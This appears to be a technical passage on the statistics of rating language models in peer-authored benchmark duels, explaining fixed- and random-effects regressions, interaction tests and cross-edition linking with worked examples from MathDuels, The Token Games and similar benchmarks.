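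Wins against opponents that were not really playing raised the other models' ratings in that game by 43 to 176 points. The recorded ratings spanned 626 points, but without the invalid data, the five remaining models were within 136 points of each other. The typical bootstrap standard error had been about 40 points, and more games under the same limit would have made the wrong ratings look even more certain.

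The wording of the instructions can matter just as much. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of the relevant turns when the prompt described the game as a story, but in 65% to 67% when the prompt gave only a formal or minimal description of the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time with each of the three prompts. Each figure comes from only ten games, but the jump for GPT-4o-mini is too large to be chance. An interval calculated from games with a single prompt would not include this variation, so evaluators should test several wordings and treat each as a stratum.

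## Fixed-effects models that separate the roles

A fixed-effects regression can make predictions even for the nearly empty groups that stratification can produce. It gives each solver, author, task type or judge one parameter and adds the parameters on the log-odds scale, so a group with few attempts gets a prediction from its solver's and author's results in other groups.

### Two solvers and two authors

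The previous section's pass rates for solvers A and B show a simple pattern when written as odds:

| | Author X's tasks | Author Y's tasks | Odds ratio, X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 90% (odds 9) | 60% (odds 1.5) | 6 |
| Solver B | 80% (odds 4) | 40% (odds 0.67) | 6 |
| Odds ratio, A to B | 2.25 | 2.25 | |

A's odds of passing are 2.25 times B's on both authors' tasks, and either solver's odds are six times higher on X's tasks than on Y's. The regression is

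ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + solver effect − author effect

where p is the probability that the solver passes. The minus sign means that a larger author effect stands for harder tasks. If the effects in each role add up to zero, the constant is 0.896, the solver effects are 0.405 for A and −0.405 for B, and the author effects are −0.896 for X and 0.896 for Y. For A on Y's tasks, this gives 0.896 + 0.405 − 0.896 = 0.405, which is the log-odds of 60%. The other three rates also come out exactly. (The constant equals Y's effect only by coincidence.)

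The gap between the solvers is ln 2.25 = 0.81, or about 141 Elo points, and the gap between the authors is ln 6 = 1.79, or about 311. The regression fits all four rates exactly here, but it might not have, because it has only three free parameters. If B had solved 50% of Y's tasks, the odds ratio between the solvers would have been 2.25 on X's tasks and 1.5 on Y's, and the single solver effect would have fallen between the two.

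The regression compares the solvers on the same author's tasks, so B's easier schedule no longer helps it. The estimate is still imprecise. If the 200 attempts in that example are treated as independent, the standard error of the solver gap is 0.43, and the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 287 Elo points. This interval just includes zero, whereas the one for the 15-point gap in pass rates just excluded it. Both intervals are approximate, and the evidence that A is better is borderline.

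### Terms for task type, judge and turn

The evaluator can add more terms:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + solver − author + task type + judge + turn

Each coefficient compares attempts that are alike in all the other respects listed.

A task-type coefficient measures how much easier one type is than another for the same solver and author. In MathDuels, every author had to write the same number of problems in each of six areas of mathematics. Xu and colleagues report average solve rates of 82.5% in discrete mathematics and 92.2% in probability and statistics, an odds ratio of about 2.5.

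The same topic term would be a mistake in some duels. In The Token Games, the model that writes a puzzle also chooses its topic, and choosing well is part of its skill. Henniger and Poesia found that their three fixed solvers solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles but 94% of those about manipulating digits. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involve cryptography. A topic term would compare those puzzles only with other models' cryptography puzzles, so GPT-5.5 would get no credit for picking a hard subject.

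A judge coefficient measures leniency. If it is 0.5 higher for one judge than for another, the first judge's odds of passing an answer are 1.65 times the second's for the same solver and author. The coefficient can't show which judge is right. The model also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every solver, so a bias towards one solver would remain in that solver's effect.

A turn coefficient measures how the odds change as a duel goes on. In a Token Games duel, rising difficulty lowered the log-odds of solving a valid puzzle from 1.62 to 1.04, an average of 0.045 per turn. Most of that fall came by the sixth turn, when the log-odds were 1.10, and there was no clear trend afterwards, so a separate coefficient for each turn would describe the change better than a straight line.

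### What the estimates require

The regression needs a constraint on each set of effects, such as making them add up to zero, for the same reason that Elo ratings need an anchor.

The contests must also link all the solvers and task-setters in one connected network. Suppose A attempts only X's tasks and passes 90%, while B attempts only Y's and passes 40%. A may be a much better solver than B, or X's tasks may be much easier than Y's, and more results of the same kind could never distinguish between these explanations.

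A third solver, C, can link A and B by attempting both sets. If C passes 80% of X's tasks and 40% of Y's, then A is 0.81 ahead of C on X's tasks and C is level with B on Y's, which puts A 0.81 ahead of B. This link is weak, because with 50 attempts behind each rate, the standard error is 0.72. It would be 0.34 if A and B had split the same 200 attempts equally and each had attempted both authors' tasks. The indirect estimate also can't be used to check the regression, because four free parameters will fit any four rates.

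A duel between two models always fails this requirement, because A attempts only B's tasks and B attempts only A's. Three models that all play each other are enough to separate the roles. The requirement will matter for The Token Games, because Henniger and Poesia expect to run only some of the possible pairings as more models join.

Perfect records cause another problem, which statisticians call separation. If a solver passes all fifty of its tasks, a higher solver effect always makes that record more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. The same happens to the gap between two authors if every solver passes all of one author's tasks and fails all of the other's. The Token Games narrowly avoids this problem because GPT-4o stumped an opponent once in 180 valid puzzles. Without that puzzle, the estimate of its author effect would be infinite.

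A penalty on large effects keeps the estimates finite. The usual penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that the effects follow a normal distribution centered on zero, and the evaluator has to choose its standard deviation. If a solver passes all fifty of its tasks, each of difficulty zero, a standard deviation of 4.5 gives an estimated pass rate of 99.5%, and a standard deviation of 1 gives 94.4%. That choice alone moves the estimate by more than 400 Elo points.

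### Testing for an interaction

The regression also assumes that the gap between two solvers is the same for every author. An evaluator can test this by calculating the odds ratio between two solvers for each author and checking whether the ratios differ by more than chance would explain.

The fixed solvers in The Token Games are well suited to the test, since they attempted nearly all the same puzzles. The table compares two of them on the valid puzzles of six of the eighteen authors:

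| Author | GPT-5.4 Nano solved | Qwen3.8 27B solved | Odds ratio, Nano to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 425 of 639 (67%) | 461 of 639 (72%) | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 218 of 670 (33%) | 232 of 670 (35%) | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 619 of 697 (89%) | 612 of 697 (88%) | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 284 of 644 (44%) | 242 of 644 (38%) | 1.31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 311 of 344 (90%) | 259 of 344 (75%) | 3.09 |
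| GPT-5.5, low setting | 209 of 240 (87%) | 153 of 240 (64%) | 3.83 |

The test uses the logarithm of each odds ratio. The variance of each logarithm is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, which for Gemini 3.1 Pro's puzzles is 1/425 + 1/214 + 1/461 + 1/178 = 0.0148. The evaluator averages the eighteen logarithms, weighting each by the reciprocal of its variance. To get the test statistic, the evaluator squares each logarithm's distance from this average, divides by that logarithm's variance, and sums the results.

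Here the average is 0.26, an odds ratio of about 1.3 in Nano's favour, and the statistic is about 100. With no interaction, the statistic would average about 17 and exceed 28 only one time in twenty. The true variances might be larger if puzzles within a duel are related, but even doubling them would leave the statistic at about 50. Excluding chance variation, the gap between the two solvers varies from author to author with a standard deviation of about 0.4, or 70 Elo points, which is larger than the average gap.

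An author's mixture of easy and hard puzzles can explain some of this variation, because it pulls an odds ratio towards 1 even when no interaction exists. But it can't push the ratio past 1, and the 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's puzzles, about 0.60 to 0.97, is entirely below 1. Interactions may matter most within a single kind of task, since SocialGym's broad mixture of games showed little sign of them.

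#### The same-laboratory test

Testing every combination of solver and author leaves little evidence about each one. If an evaluator suspects a particular interaction, adding a single term for it to the model gives a more sensitive test. For example, models from the same laboratory might be better at solving each other's puzzles because they share training methods or data. Henniger and Poesia fitted a regression with an effect for each author and each solver, plus an indicator that equals 1 when both come from the same laboratory.

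The odds ratio for the indicator was 1.03, which raises a typical solve rate by half a percentage point. Repeating the regression with the laboratory labels shuffled among the models gave a p-value of 0.87, so chance alone often produced an association at least this strong.

This is good evidence against a large advantage but not against a moderate one. If the p-value is two-sided and the estimate is roughly normal, the data are compatible with odds ratios from about 0.7 to 1.5, or anything from a loss of seven percentage points to a gain of six. The result also comes mainly from two companies' models. Of the 306 pairings of an author with a different solver, 46 pair models from the same laboratory, and in 40 of those the laboratory is OpenAI or Anthropic. If one company's models had an advantage with each other's puzzles and the other's had a disadvantage, the two effects could offset each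 other in the single indicator.

### Three ways to model difficulty

An effect for each author treats all of its tasks as equally hard. Two of the benchmarks instead allow for differences between tasks by the same author:

| | Token Games regression | MathDuels | Critique-Resilient Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of a task | One effect per author | One difficulty per problem | Author strength plus an adjustment per question |
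| Author's score | Not used in the ratings | Average difficulty, with a cap | Author strength |
| Perfect records | No solver or author has one | Penalty on difficulties | Penalty on all effects |

#### MathDuels

Xu and colleagues fit a Rasch model, which gives each of the 559 valid problems its own difficulty. They fix Grok 4.1 Fast's solver rating at 1500 and estimate all the other abilities and difficulties together.

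They say a right answer to a hard problem is more informative than one to an easy problem. But when all solvers attempt the same problems, a Rasch model ranks them only by how many they get right. Two solvers with ten right answers each would have the same rating, even if one solved the ten hardest problems and the other the ten easiest.

In MathDuels, problem difficulties affect the ranking of models because no model attempts its own problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best author, therefore received easier problems than its rivals did, and the Rasch model adjusts for this.

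The author rating caps the difficulty of problems that the author answered wrongly at the average difficulty of those it answered correctly. If that average is 1450, a wrongly answered problem rated 1900 counts as 1450, while one rated 1200 still counts as 1200. The cap keeps an author from raising its rating by writing hard problems that it can't answer, but it also means that the rating mixes difficulty with accuracy.

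The penalty matters more for authors than for solvers. Without it, problems that every solver solved would have an estimated difficulty of minus infinity. Suppose eighteen solvers, each with an ability of 3, all solve a problem. Its estimated difficulty is −1.25 if the penalty is 0.1 times the squared difficulty, and −2.78, or 266 Elo points lower, if the multiplier is 0.01. If such problems made up 60% of one author's set and 20% of another's, the lighter penalty would lower the first author's rating by about 106 points relative to the second's, with the solvers' abilities held fixed.

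Estimating hundreds of problem difficulties together with the solvers' abilities also tends to exaggerate the gaps between solvers. With eighteen solvers per problem, the gaps are inflated by roughly 6%, although the penalty may offset some of this.

#### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Marro and colleagues combine the two approaches in their itemized bipartite Bradley–Terry model. The model is bipartite because it treats solvers and authors as separate groups, with a strength for each solver and each author. It is itemized because each question has its own adjustment.

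Even when the solver strengths add up to zero, adding 1 to an author's strength and subtracting 1 from all its question adjustments would change no prediction. The penalties resolve this ambiguity because they correspond to a bell curve around zero for each kind of effect, with standard deviations of 4.48 for solvers, 5.76 for authors and 1 for questions. Shifting an author's strength is therefore penalized much less than shifting all its question adjustments by the same amount. For an author with 44 questions, the average adjustment is less than a thousandth of the author's strength, so that strength is practically the average difficulty of its questions.

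The result resembles a MathDuels author rating, but the two penalties affect easy questions differently. If every solver answers a question correctly, the penalty here moves its estimated difficulty towards the average of its author's other questions, while the MathDuels penalty moves it towards one value common to all authors.

Empirical Bayes sets the standard deviations for solvers and authors by picking the values that make the full set of results most probable. The main text describes the standard deviation for questions as chosen the same way, but an appendix lists it as fixed arbitrarily at 1. If questions by the same author vary in difficulty more than this value implies, the fit will underestimate how hard the hardest questions are and overestimate the difficulty of the easiest.

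Authors in this protocol also have to find the errors in solvers' answers, which could count as a third role. Marro and colleagues considered giving it a separate parameter but found that they could not identify it from the results. When an author doesn't challenge an answer, the question may have been easy, which should lower the author's rating as a question writer, or the author may have missed a mistake, which should lower its rating as a critic. The recorded outcome is the same in both cases, so a high author strength may reflect hard questions, sharp criticism or both.

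In the resulting ranking of solvers, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro form the top group. Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-4o come next, and GPT-3.5 is last. The rank correlation between solver and author strength is 0.69. Llama 4 Maverick ranks notably higher as a solver than as an author, and the reverse is true of GPT-4o.

The 92.2% accuracy on questions left out of the fit is evidence that interactions do not decide most results. An unseen question has no estimated adjustment, so these predictions relied on solver and author strengths alone. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.061, compared with 0.229 for predicting the overall rate every time. The predictions were accurate partly because the wide gap between the strongest and weakest solvers makes many results easy to predict.

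The solver ranking also stayed nearly the same when the prompts changed. In a smaller experiment with two authors and seven solvers, the researchers removed the guidance on what makes a good question or answer, or stopped telling authors that their own answers would be checked. Rank correlations between the prompt versions were 0.89 or 1. The lower figure corresponds to one solver moving two places.

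### Random effects

The question adjustments are random effects, meaning that the evaluator treats them as draws from a common distribution. This pulls the estimate of each random effect towards the group average, most strongly when there are few results for it, whereas a fixed effect depends only on the results for its own solver or author.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses random effects for twelve language models that each played the same 100 games. The player sees three items, such as three vertebrates, and has to discover a broader hidden category, such as animals. It proposes more sets of three, and an oracle answers whether each set fits. The same language model plays both parts through separate calls, so a game may fail because the player reasons badly or because the oracle gives a wrong answer.

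To separate these causes, the researchers fitted a regression to all 1,200 games. One term, which they call confirmation bias, is the share of proposals that the player expected to fit its current hypothesis. Such proposals can't expose a hypothesis that is too narrow. Another term indicates whether a human annotator found an oracle error in the game. The regression also includes a random effect for each language model.

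The random effects have an estimated standard deviation of 0.553. After allowing for the other two terms, a language model one standard deviation above the average has 1.74 times the average model's odds of success, a lead of about 96 Elo points. The coefficient for confirmation bias is −4.15. Raising the share of confirming proposals by ten percentage points multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.415, or about 0.66.

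The oracle-error coefficient is −0.12, an odds ratio of 0.89, with an interval of roughly 0.66 to 1.2. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that oracle errors had a negligible effect, but their measure is crude. The annotator checked at most two replies per game, so some games in the error-free group probably contained errors. Such misclassification usually biases a coefficient towards zero. The researchers call their estimate conservative because they think the measure overstates the error rate, but the coefficient could still be too close to zero.

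The design also limits how well the regression can separate the two roles, because each model was its own oracle. A model's effect combines its average quality as player and as oracle, just as A's ability and X's difficulty are inseparable when A attempts only X's tasks. Pairing each player with several oracles would solve this. Adding an effect for each of the 100 games would also help, since some categories are probably harder for every player.

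Random effects are a good choice for questions or tasks because there are many of them, each has few results, and some have perfect records. Random effects also suit claims about a wider population, such as how much a new author's tasks are likely to differ in difficulty from those already seen.

Fixed effects are better when the evaluator wants to compare particular solvers and has plenty of results for each. They are also safer when the solver effects may be correlated with other terms in the regression, because random effects assume no correlation. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, GPT-5.2-Chat had an average confirmation bias of 27.3%, while the models without extended reasoning ranged from 66% to 82%. Some of the estimated harm from confirmation bias may therefore reflect other differences between strong and weak models. With 100 games per model, fixed effects would have been practical and compared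 each model only with itself.

### From coefficients to a pass rate

A solver effect of 0.405 means little to most readers. To turn it into a pass rate, the evaluator chooses a reference set of tasks, uses the regression to predict each solver's probability of passing each task, and averages the probabilities for each solver. Statisticians call the result a standardised prediction.

With a reference set drawn half from X and half from Y, the average pass rates are 75% for A and 60% for B. They match the equal-weight rates in the previous section because the regression fits this example exactly. Unlike equal weighting, the regression can also predict missing pass rates. Suppose a new solver, D, attempts only X's tasks and passes 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Moving from X's tasks to Y's divides the odds by 6, so D's predicted odds on Y's tasks are 7 to 18, or 28%. Averaging the two rates gives D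 a standardised pass rate of 49%. The 28% depends entirely on the assumption that D finds Y's tasks harder to the same degree as A and B do, so the evaluator should mark it as a prediction.

Averaging the two difficulties before predicting a probability would give A 79% and B 62%, instead of 75% and 60%, because equal changes in log-odds do not produce equal changes in percentage. For the same reason, the averages of 75% and 60% imply an odds ratio of 2, although the ratio is 2.25 on each author's tasks. A solver coefficient can therefore change when an evaluator adds a term for difficulty, even if every solver has the same mixture of tasks. Standardised pass rates avoid this problem and are easier to compare between studies that use the same reference set.

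If solvers and authors interact, which solver ranks higher can also depend on the reference set. Nano solved 81% of all the valid Token Games puzzles it attempted, and Qwen solved 77%. But on a reference set drawn equally from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen would lead by 53% to 50%.

### Common tasks and scores over time

When a new edition of a benchmark has new authors and solvers, the regression for that edition has its own zero point. Tasks that appear unchanged in both editions can link the two scales.

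Suppose thirty common tasks have an average difficulty of 0.2 in the first edition and −0.5 in the second. The tasks are the same, so the difference must come from the scales' zero points, and the evaluator adds 0.7 to every solver strength and difficulty in the second edition. A new solver with a strength of 1.0 then has a strength of 1.7 on the first edition's scale. If the best solver in the first edition had a strength of 1.0, its predicted pass rate on a common task of average difficulty is 69%, compared with 82% for the new solver. Fitting both editions in one regression, with a single difficulty for each common task, also puts them on the same scale.

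The link between editions has its own margin of error. If each difficulty has an independent standard error of 0.6 in each edition, the shift estimated from thirty common tasks has a standard error of 0.15, or 27 Elo points. An error in the shift moves every new solver by the same amount, so testing more solvers would not reduce it. The common tasks should also vary in difficulty, since a task that every solver passes adds little information about the scale.

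Leaked tasks are a more serious danger. If the common tasks get into training data, newer solvers will pass them more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. A false drop of 0.5 in their difficulty would overstate every new solver's progress by 87 points. The evaluator can look for common tasks whose difficulty fell much more than the rest and remove them from the link. That check fails if all the common tasks leaked, so keeping them private is safer.

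MathDuels instead links its runs through one solver, the Grok model fixed at 1500. An unchanged solver can link runs as common tasks do, but if Grok did unusually badly on new authors' problems, every other solver would appear to have improved. Several unchanged solvers or a set of common tasks would make such a shift easier to notice.

Without a reference set, the regression can separate solving from authoring but can't determine how often a solver succeeds. The odds ratio of 2.25 between A and B is consistent with pass rates of 90% and 80%, or with rates of about 2.2% and 1%.
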